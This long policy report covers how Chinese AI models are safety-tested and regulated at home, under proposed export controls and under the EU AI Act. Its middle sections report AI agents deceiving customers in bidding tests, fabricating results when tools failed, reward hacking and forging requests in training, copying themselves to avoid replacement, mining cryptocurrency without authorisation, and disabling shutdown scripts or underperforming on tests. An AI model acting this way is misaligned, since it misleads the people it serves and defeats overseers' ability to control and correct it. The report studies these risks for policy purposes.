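DeepSeek publishes both useful results and general statements of the kind that SemiAnalysis left out. In its public document on how it trains models, DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, uses specialised data to bring models closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review. These statements may be true, but a buyer cannot learn from them how often a particular model fails.

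DeepSeek's technical papers are more informative. In one result, according to Lingua Sinica, a DeepSeek model had a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing this unfavourable comparison. The company says a "risk control system" solves the problem. If that system is separate software on DeepSeek's servers, as the description suggests, the higher rate is still the relevant one for people who host the model themselves.

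In September 2026 DeepSeek also disclosed that agents in its training system had looked for answers through channels they were not meant to use, and had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. This behavior is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. DeepSeek responded by tightening access controls. The disclosure is valuable because it concerns a system in normal use at the company, and because deployers can act on it, for example by preventing agents from writing to the log that records user requests.

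Z.ai has taken some steps that resemble American practice. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that the company released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 and is investing heavily in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. A staged release gives a developer time to find and fix problems before everyone has the weights.

Z.ai also published cyber results for GLM-5.3. It found that, of the models it tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the benchmark that CAISI and UK AISI used for Kimi K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a website to disclose software flaws that its models had found. Z.ai claims more than 2,400 such flaws and rates over 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity.

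A result like this suggests that the model could be misused, but Z.ai has a commercial reason to publish it, because security companies want a model that is good at finding flaws. A buyer concerned about misuse would also need to know how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests, which the benchmark does not measure. An outside test of the earlier GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a French non-profit, shows why capability and safety need to be measured separately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them on safety.

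New departments and job titles are weaker evidence than test results. ByteDance, for example, has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility at TikTok. But the work that TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists is almost entirely about data:

- finding and cleaning it;
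- generating synthetic data;
- setting standards and checking quality.

Good training data can make a model safer, but nothing on this list amounts to testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities.

### Risk tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

The fullest Chinese safety work in public comes from research institutes. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published results from testing models against it. The tests covered seven areas:

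1. cyber attacks;
2. biological and chemical risks;
3. persuasion and manipulation;
4. AI research that an AI system carries out without human control;
5. deception and scheming;
6. self-replication;
7. collusion between AI systems.

The framework uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model is between the lines, in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its protections and control who can use the model. The developer should not further develop or deploy a model that crosses a red line. In the 2025 tests, every model was in the green or yellow zone.

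This is similar in design to the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but Shanghai AI Laboratory does not control the companies whose models it tests. If a Qwen model crossed a red line, the framework would call for suspension, and Alibaba would decide whether to follow it. The 2025 result is also too old to be strong evidence about current models, since it came a year before Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 because the models' general abilities were advancing quickly.

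Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers and gives each a risk index for cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, with higher scores indicating greater risk. In its early results, the highest score to date had risen within a year by 31 percent for cyber attacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low scores, while the cyber scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. Since GPT and Claude models were among the most capable at the time, their low scores suggest that the index weights safeguards heavily.

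In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the list of posts in its *AI Safety in China*. Some of the rise may come from changes in the tests between the two versions.

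A Beijing organisation published early results in which American models did better than Chinese ones, so foreign officials who distrust CAISI could look there for other evidence. A major state-affiliated think tank also produced unwelcome findings when it tested coding models. Most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank accepted that highly advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

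### Tests of agents built on Chinese models

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that it had examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of what they were allowed to do (details in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Straits Times). It found no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped onto the wider internet or evaded a shutdown. Researchers designed many of the experiments to provoke failures, and people outside China built or ran some of the agents.

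In a March 2026 experiment, Chinese university researchers and the security company 360 had agents compete for a simulated business contract. Each agent received information on what its product could do and what the customer wanted, then made a bid. Agents made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and with Kimi K2, and in 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Rates of 84 or 88 percent can't rise by 20 points, so either the increase refers to a different measure or the high rates come from the later rounds.

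American models behaved similarly in the same test, so choosing an American supplier would not have avoided the problem. The test is also unusually close to a planned use, because Chinese government guidance issued in May 2026 lists bidding and tendering among the tasks agents could do. A company that let an agent write its bids could make false statements to a customer without any employee deciding to lie.

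Another study, by researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Some guessed, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting the failure. The researchers distinguished this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model presents an invention as fact, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. At a telecom operator, a maintenance agent that behaved this way could report a completed check on equipment it never reached.

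In a controlled laboratory experiment from Fudan University in March 2025, a system built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found information suggesting that it would be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment, although nobody had told it to replicate. The experiment does not show that the system could have survived on the open internet, where it would have needed a powerful computer and a way to avoid detection. Qwen2.5 is also an old model by now.

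The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that without being told to, it had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and used computing resources to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no sign that the agent had established itself on the other machine. Because researchers did not stage this case, it is more informative about real use than staged tests are.

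Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit that researches AI risk, told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He did not consider the examples particularly dangerous yet, but expected misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve. Much of this evidence comes from universities, so a count of developers' own model cards and launch notes would not include it. A buyer who searched only for what Alibaba publishes about Qwen could miss the tender experiment and the Fudan study.

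Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. Even if they do, their tests cannot replace monitoring an agent where it runs. In the ROME case, security systems detected the agent's activity while it was running. A company that hosts its own Qwen agent could, for example, set an alert for any connection the agent opens that its task does not require.

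## China's own rules and whether they follow a model abroad

Chinese developers publish few safety results, but they work under binding rules at home. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to test it and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. No American federal law requires anything similar. The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives an unofficial English translation.

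### Testing, filing and labelling

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This sounds narrow, but regulators apply it to chatbots that anyone in China can use. The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. The provider checks its training data, which must come from lawful sources. It should reject a source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful.
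2. It writes banks of test questions and scores the model's answers.
3. It sends the results to CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to CAC in Beijing.
4. Once the filing is complete, it launches the service with a user agreement, a complaints channel and labels on generated content.
5. If it later finds illegal output, it must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

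The details of the second step come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a provider that ignored it would struggle to complete a filing.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
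|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by avoiding them.

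China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They apply to services that the Interim Measures and two related regulations already cover, so they have much the same territorial limits. An Indonesian company running a downloaded image model would not have to add either label under Chinese law.

### Which risks the tests cover

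The standard groups 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The first group includes terrorism and violence, so a model that readily explained how to build a bomb would probably fail. But the standard includes no test of whether a model can break into a network, help someone make a pathogen or escape its operator's control. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to malware, biological weapons and self-replicating AI, but set no pass mark for any of them.

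Tests made of single questions would also miss some of these dangers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 usually refused openly malicious requests but never refused the long exploit-building tasks, which are unlike the questions in a question bank.

According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis similarly found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risk based on what a model can do.

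A Chinese official has acknowledged part of this gap. Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that methods for evaluating high-risk autonomous capabilities and monitoring deployed systems still need work. When CAICT tried to reproduce recently reported incidents, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu called for stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and for new evaluations after major updates or when a model gains tools or permissions, which suggests that Chinese law does not already require such tests.

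The CAC may still know far more about a model than its foreign users do. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators on request, and requires officials to keep commercial secrets confidential. A bank abroad could ask a provider for the assessment it filed, but Article 19 gives the bank no right to see it.

### Jakarta, Nairobi and a cloud region abroad

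The Interim Measures cover services to "the public in the [mainland] PRC". Article 2 excludes companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the drafters narrowed the scope from an earlier version by removing the word "develops" and dropping services that reach the public only indirectly.

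Suppose a company in Jakarta downloads a Qwen model and runs it for Indonesian customers. The Measures do not apply to that service. If Alibaba also offers the model in a public Chinese app, it will have tested the model for that purpose. The download will include the refusals Alibaba trained into the weights, but not Alibaba's filters or later corrections. Indonesia has no clear, enforceable rules on AI development, according to The Wire China, so the company may be free to launch without a test under either country's law.

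The DeepSeek models that CAISI downloaded and tested repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, so these narratives can still reach Indonesian users through a model's weights. China's content rules give developers a reason to train models this way, but the results do not show how much of the behaviour comes from the rules rather than the training data. Indonesian users could therefore be exposed to the political effects of Chinese regulation without having access to its complaints channel or being covered by its duty to correct errors.

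When a bank in Nairobi buys access to a Chinese API, the provider still runs the model. Article 22 of the Measures counts a company that sells API access as a provider, but that does not extend the Measures to customers outside China. If the requests run on servers in China, the country's Personal Information Protection Law should apply to the customer data, but that law does not require anyone to test whether the model gives the bank's customers dangerous advice. A bank in Shanghai that used the same model only for internal work would also fall outside the Measures, so the gap is not limited to exports.

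The third case is a Huawei cloud region abroad, where Huawei runs the machines and local customers choose the models. The Interim Measures apply only if a customer serves the mainland Chinese public. For all other uses, safety depends on the host country's law and the contract. Huawei is still subject to China's National Intelligence Law, so Beijing could make demands of Huawei without having any duty to protect Huawei's customers there.

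China does regulate AI services that come in from abroad, and under Article 20, CAC can have other agencies block those that break Chinese rules. The Measures protect users in mainland China, whatever the provider's nationality, and leave other governments to protect users elsewhere. This is a common way to write a consumer law, but it does little for people in a country that has no AI law yet.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

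TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is China's main official description of the risks that the filing tests leave out, but it has no legal force. TC260 released this third version on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It describes models that acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions.

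In a separate box, the framework cites industry reports that some models disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems. The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may launch a cyber attack to complete it. American laboratories describe much the same dangers, so Chinese officials are thinking about more than censorship.

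The framework describes weaknesses in both closed and open models. It criticises closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit them. With open models, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. TC260 also lists export controls imposed by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* says the framework's appendices set out five levels of risk and a scheme for managing agents. Each agent would get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person would approve high-risk actions, and the operator would cancel the agent's credentials when retiring it. A telecom operator in any country could copy this scheme without asking China or the developer.

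The framework does not, however, require any of this. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, wrote that the previous version was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. SemiAnalysis found that version 3.0 still imposes no duties linked to a model's capabilities.

TC260's frameworks do lead to standards, but slowly. In January 2025, the committee published a list of planned standards to carry out its 2024 framework. It had not yet updated that list for the 2025 version of the framework when *AI Safety in China #26* appeared, and it has since issued another framework.

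Binding rules may come first for AI agents. In a May 2026 policy, CAC and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the world's first.

Even a mandatory Chinese standard might not apply to an agent supplied abroad, because Article 26 of China's Standardization Law leaves the technical requirements for exported products and services to the contract. A foreign buyer that wanted the standard to apply would be wise to include it in the contract, but a company that downloads free weights has no negotiated contract.

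### The Cybersecurity Law and the draft export controls

China amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no test for models. The amendment also lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations and individuals for a wider range of activities that endanger China's cybersecurity. These powers are meant to protect China and do not help users elsewhere, such as in Kenya, who are harmed by a Chinese model.

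Export control is the only area where Beijing has moved to regulate Chinese models abroad. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, which attributed the information to three unnamed people.

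On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology released a public draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. Consultation was due to run until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Companies must register before they sell any of these technologies abroad, license them to foreigners or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

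Press accounts differ on which models the draft covers. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes models that are trained on "important data" (roughly, data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety) and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats training on such data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for coverage, and adds a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Only the second reading would cover a very large model trained without important data.

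Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max reach the size threshold. DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, though the rules could still cover it because of its ranking. If the safety ranking works as reported, a model could also face more control because it did well on safety.

For a model that the draft covers, the treatment would depend on how it reaches the foreign user.

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
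|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Installed abroad on the Chinese provider's own infrastructure | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign company's infrastructure | An export, with no automatic licence mentioned unless the model is open source |
| Open weights | Outside the controls if already public; otherwise simpler procedures, such as an automatic licence |

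The bank in Nairobi would notice no change, and the company in Jakarta could keep any model it had already downloaded. The developer of the next large model might need a licence before publishing the weights. A Huawei cloud region would probably qualify for the automatic licence if Huawei installed its own model, but it is less clear whether the region would qualify if Huawei installed Moonshot's.

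The Commerce Ministry says the controls are meant to stop hostile groups from using Chinese AI against critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. An export licence could serve these aims if officials tested the model first or attached safety conditions, but the published accounts mention neither. As described, the licence determines who may receive the technology and is not evidence that the model is safe.

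Chinese rules can also reduce what foreign users learn. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reports that Z.ai has removed its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Companies must report serious cyber incidents to the Chinese authorities, but, as in the United States, no general rule requires them to tell the public.

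### Open models and developing countries

Beijing presents open models as a way for poorer countries to take part in AI. In its plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council argues that the technology must not become "a game for rich countries and rich people", and Xi Jinping told the 2025 APEC summit that China would deepen open-source cooperation. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry said that no country or company could solve AI's problems alone and that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework's appendices add respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

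Critics see a strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They can cite Xi, who told the Politburo in 2018 that leadership in AI would have a "lead goose effect", with other countries following China as a flock follows its leader. The Wire China compares the approach to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside, with developing countries as the countryside and American AI as the city. The House committees make a similar argument about state support for open-weight models.

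Evidence from Southeast Asian users partly supports Beijing's account. Foong Chee Mun, who runs YTL AI Labs in Malaysia, told The Wire China that open source is "something that you can control", whereas the creators of closed systems will always control them. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to the region's languages. Users who can choose among such models don't depend heavily on China. But a Malaysian consultant told the same publication that his company wants the biggest models and finds no Western open-source equivalent, so users with demanding work have fewer options.

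Commercial motives can explain much of the openness even if there is no grand strategy. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies, as fast followers, gave up revenue in return for trust and worldwide adoption. Now that they have customers, some are starting to charge. MiniMax's new licence, for example, gives it a share of the proceeds from especially profitable uses. Z.ai earned more in Southeast Asia than anywhere else outside China in the first half of 2025.

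The export draft is the critics' best evidence, but it is not conclusive. It leaves API access unrestricted, which the provider can cut off, and puts new conditions on transferring the weights, which would let customers carry on without the provider. These rules would suit a government that wanted to keep customers dependent, but also one worried about misuse, because a provider can monitor an API and block an attacker but cannot recall weights. The promise of easier licensing for open-source models counts against the dependence explanation. How officials apply that promise to the next model as large as Kimi K3 will be a better guide to the motive than either government's speeches.

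American policy creates a similar dependence. When the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company disabled them for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. A company in Jakarta that had downloaded a Qwen model would have been able to keep using it during that suspension, and would be able to do the same under a Chinese export ban, but it would have to find its own security fixes and a replacement when the model became outdated.

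## How the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act reach a foreign provider

China's rules leave other governments to protect their own users. The EU and South Korea have tried to do this by putting duties directly on foreign AI providers. The EU's law is stricter, but it requires safety testing only for the most advanced models, and some well-known Chinese open-weight models are probably not among them.

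### Which foreign models the EU Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current wording, which changed in July 2026. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's examples, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include providing it through an API, a cloud service, a public repository or a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. Moonshot therefore doesn't need a European office for the Act to apply to Kimi K3. Publishing the weights where European businesses could download them was probably enough.

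Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so the large Chinese language models easily exceed the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

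### Duties above and below 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", large-scale risk that only the most advanced models pose. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

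| Duty of a provider outside the EU | Free, open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
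| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The first three rows come from Article 53, the fourth from Article 54 and the last from Article 55. Only Article 55 requires a provider to test for dangerous behaviour. The technical documentation under Article 53 must include the results of the model's evaluation, but that article doesn't require testing for cyber or biological capabilities. The developer of a model without systemic risk could therefore comply fully with the Act and never find out whether the model helps with cyber attacks.

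The EU AI Act does not presume that DeepSeek's R1 carries systemic risk, although a later version of R1 did badly in CAISI's hijacking tests. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which the company says has 37 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3×10^24 operations for V3, a third of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. R1 also came out before 2 August 2025, and according to the European Commission, the Act applies to such older models only from 2 August 2027. Kimi K3 is much larger and may well be above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could save buyers from making these estimates themselves.

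To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish information about its architecture and use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it requires payment for commercial use under a second licence, or if it collects personal data in return for access, unless strictly for security. MiniMax's new revenue-sharing licence would probably not qualify.

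The authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that the Commission can contact instead of the provider. It must check that the provider has met its duties, keep the documentation for ten years and cooperate with regulators. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on data protection and online platforms use the same arrangement. The arrangement makes sense for a company such as Alibaba that sells services in Europe. But because of the exemption, many open-weight models don't need a representative, and their developers may have no other presence in the EU.

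### What the code of practice adds

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, as Arab48 explains. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. The Act itself is much less specific than the code about how a provider should assess risks.

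Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. Providers that do not sign, including all the Chinese developers in August 2025, have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because under Article 53 only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of conformity. The code is separate from a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

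### An operator that fine-tunes a Chinese model

Suppose a European telecom operator downloads a Chinese open-weight model with 30 billion active parameters and trains it further on one billion tokens of customer-service conversations. For each active parameter, a token takes about two operations to produce a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total is:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20 operations

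A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it can use one of two substitutes.

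| Original model | Substitute threshold | Training tokens the operator would need to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or 3.3×10^22 operations | About 185 billion |
| With systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 operations | About 18.5 trillion |

The operator has used about half of one percent of the lower threshold, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model. The result is usually even clearer if the operator knows how the original was trained. Both the operator and the developer train the same number of active parameters, so to become a provider the operator would need about a third as many tokens as the developer used, or trillions for a modern model.

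The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A company that retrains a model heavily to sell it, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, is more likely to become one. If it did, it would have to document only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, it would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

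The one-third rule is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Going by the House committees' cost estimate, removing most of a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The European Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, because the rule is only an indicator and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. But a company that relied on the indicator would reasonably conclude that it had no duties as a model provider.

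If the Chinese developer has not appointed a representative in the EU, the operator still doesn't become the provider, because Article 54 puts the duty to appoint one on the developer and does not transfer it to anyone else. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the developer doesn't need a representative. Otherwise the developer is in breach, and the operator may struggle to get answers from it. A European platform that hosts the weights does not take over the duty either, because the Act's definitions of importer and distributor cover AI systems but not models.

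If a developer's licence excludes use in the EU, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes its provider, according to the Future of Life Institute, even if that company has not trained the model at all. The licences for several of Tencent's Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It is less clear who the provider is if the company uses the model only for internal work that doesn't affect customers.

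Tencent can avoid the Act's duties for these models by excluding Europe from the licence. An operator that uses them in the EU anyway would probably be breaking the licence, and a licence that prohibits use in the EU is unlikely to meet the conditions of the open-source exemption. The operator could then have to document the training process for regulators and publish a summary of the training data, without having had access to either. A European company therefore has reason to read the licence before downloading a model.

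### The operator's own duties

The operator has duties for what it builds even when it isn't the model's provider. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system that runs on it, such as a customer-service chatbot. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if it is also the only user. The telecom operator in the example is therefore both provider and deployer of its chatbot. Since August 2026 it has had to ensure that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It must also mark the chatbot's output in a machine-readable way, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

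Much stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as public telecom networks. The amended definition covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An agent that can reroute traffic might qualify if its failure could cut off emergency calls, while an agent that summarises fault reports for engineers is unlikely to.

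If the operator buys a high-risk system from another company, its main duties as a deployer are to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If it builds the system itself on a downloaded model, it also has the provider's duties, which include managing risks and checking accuracy and security before use. Of the EU rules, these provider duties come closest to requiring tests of an agent under the conditions in which it will run. The operator would have to do much of this work without help, because the developer of a free, open-source model without systemic risk does not have to give the operator technical information.

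None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission says that systems already in service when the rules begin come under them only after a significant modification, but it gives the original start date of August 2026. If the exemption has moved with the postponement, an operator could avoid the rules for years by installing an agent before December 2027 and changing it little afterwards.

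National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many have been slow to prepare. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

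The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so his date is probably when they received the requests. The later date fits a LinkedIn post about enforcing the Act that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote that weekend.

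In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission had at first said only that it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming them or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

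It is also unclear what the Commission asked the Chinese companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that questions on safety went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20. Mondaq describes more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better. If the Chinese companies received only the copyright questions, the Commission will learn little from the requests about whether their models are safe.

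The safety questions covered independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations. This could be valuable for Chinese models because so few of their developers publish such evaluations. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and there is no public sign that it has fined a Chinese provider or restricted a Chinese model under the Act.

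If a provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and has discussed them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office could download the weights of a Chinese open-weight model and start evaluating it without the developer's help, as CAISI did. The results would still come after release, and if the developer withheld its test data, the AI Office would face the same limits as CAISI.

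The AI Office has also opened complaint and whistleblower channels. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can report a provider it believes has broken Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The telecom operator could use the complaints channel to report a developer that had failed to provide information it owed. Without outside reports, the Commission may learn of problems late. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

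### What a fine or ban can do about downloaded weights

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to the provider, so they work best when the provider runs the service. If the Commission restricted a model that Alibaba offers through its own cloud, Alibaba could block European customers the same day. A fine would also be a real threat to a company of Alibaba's size with business in Europe, but it would be harder to collect from a Beijing start-up that has no European assets and gives its weights away.

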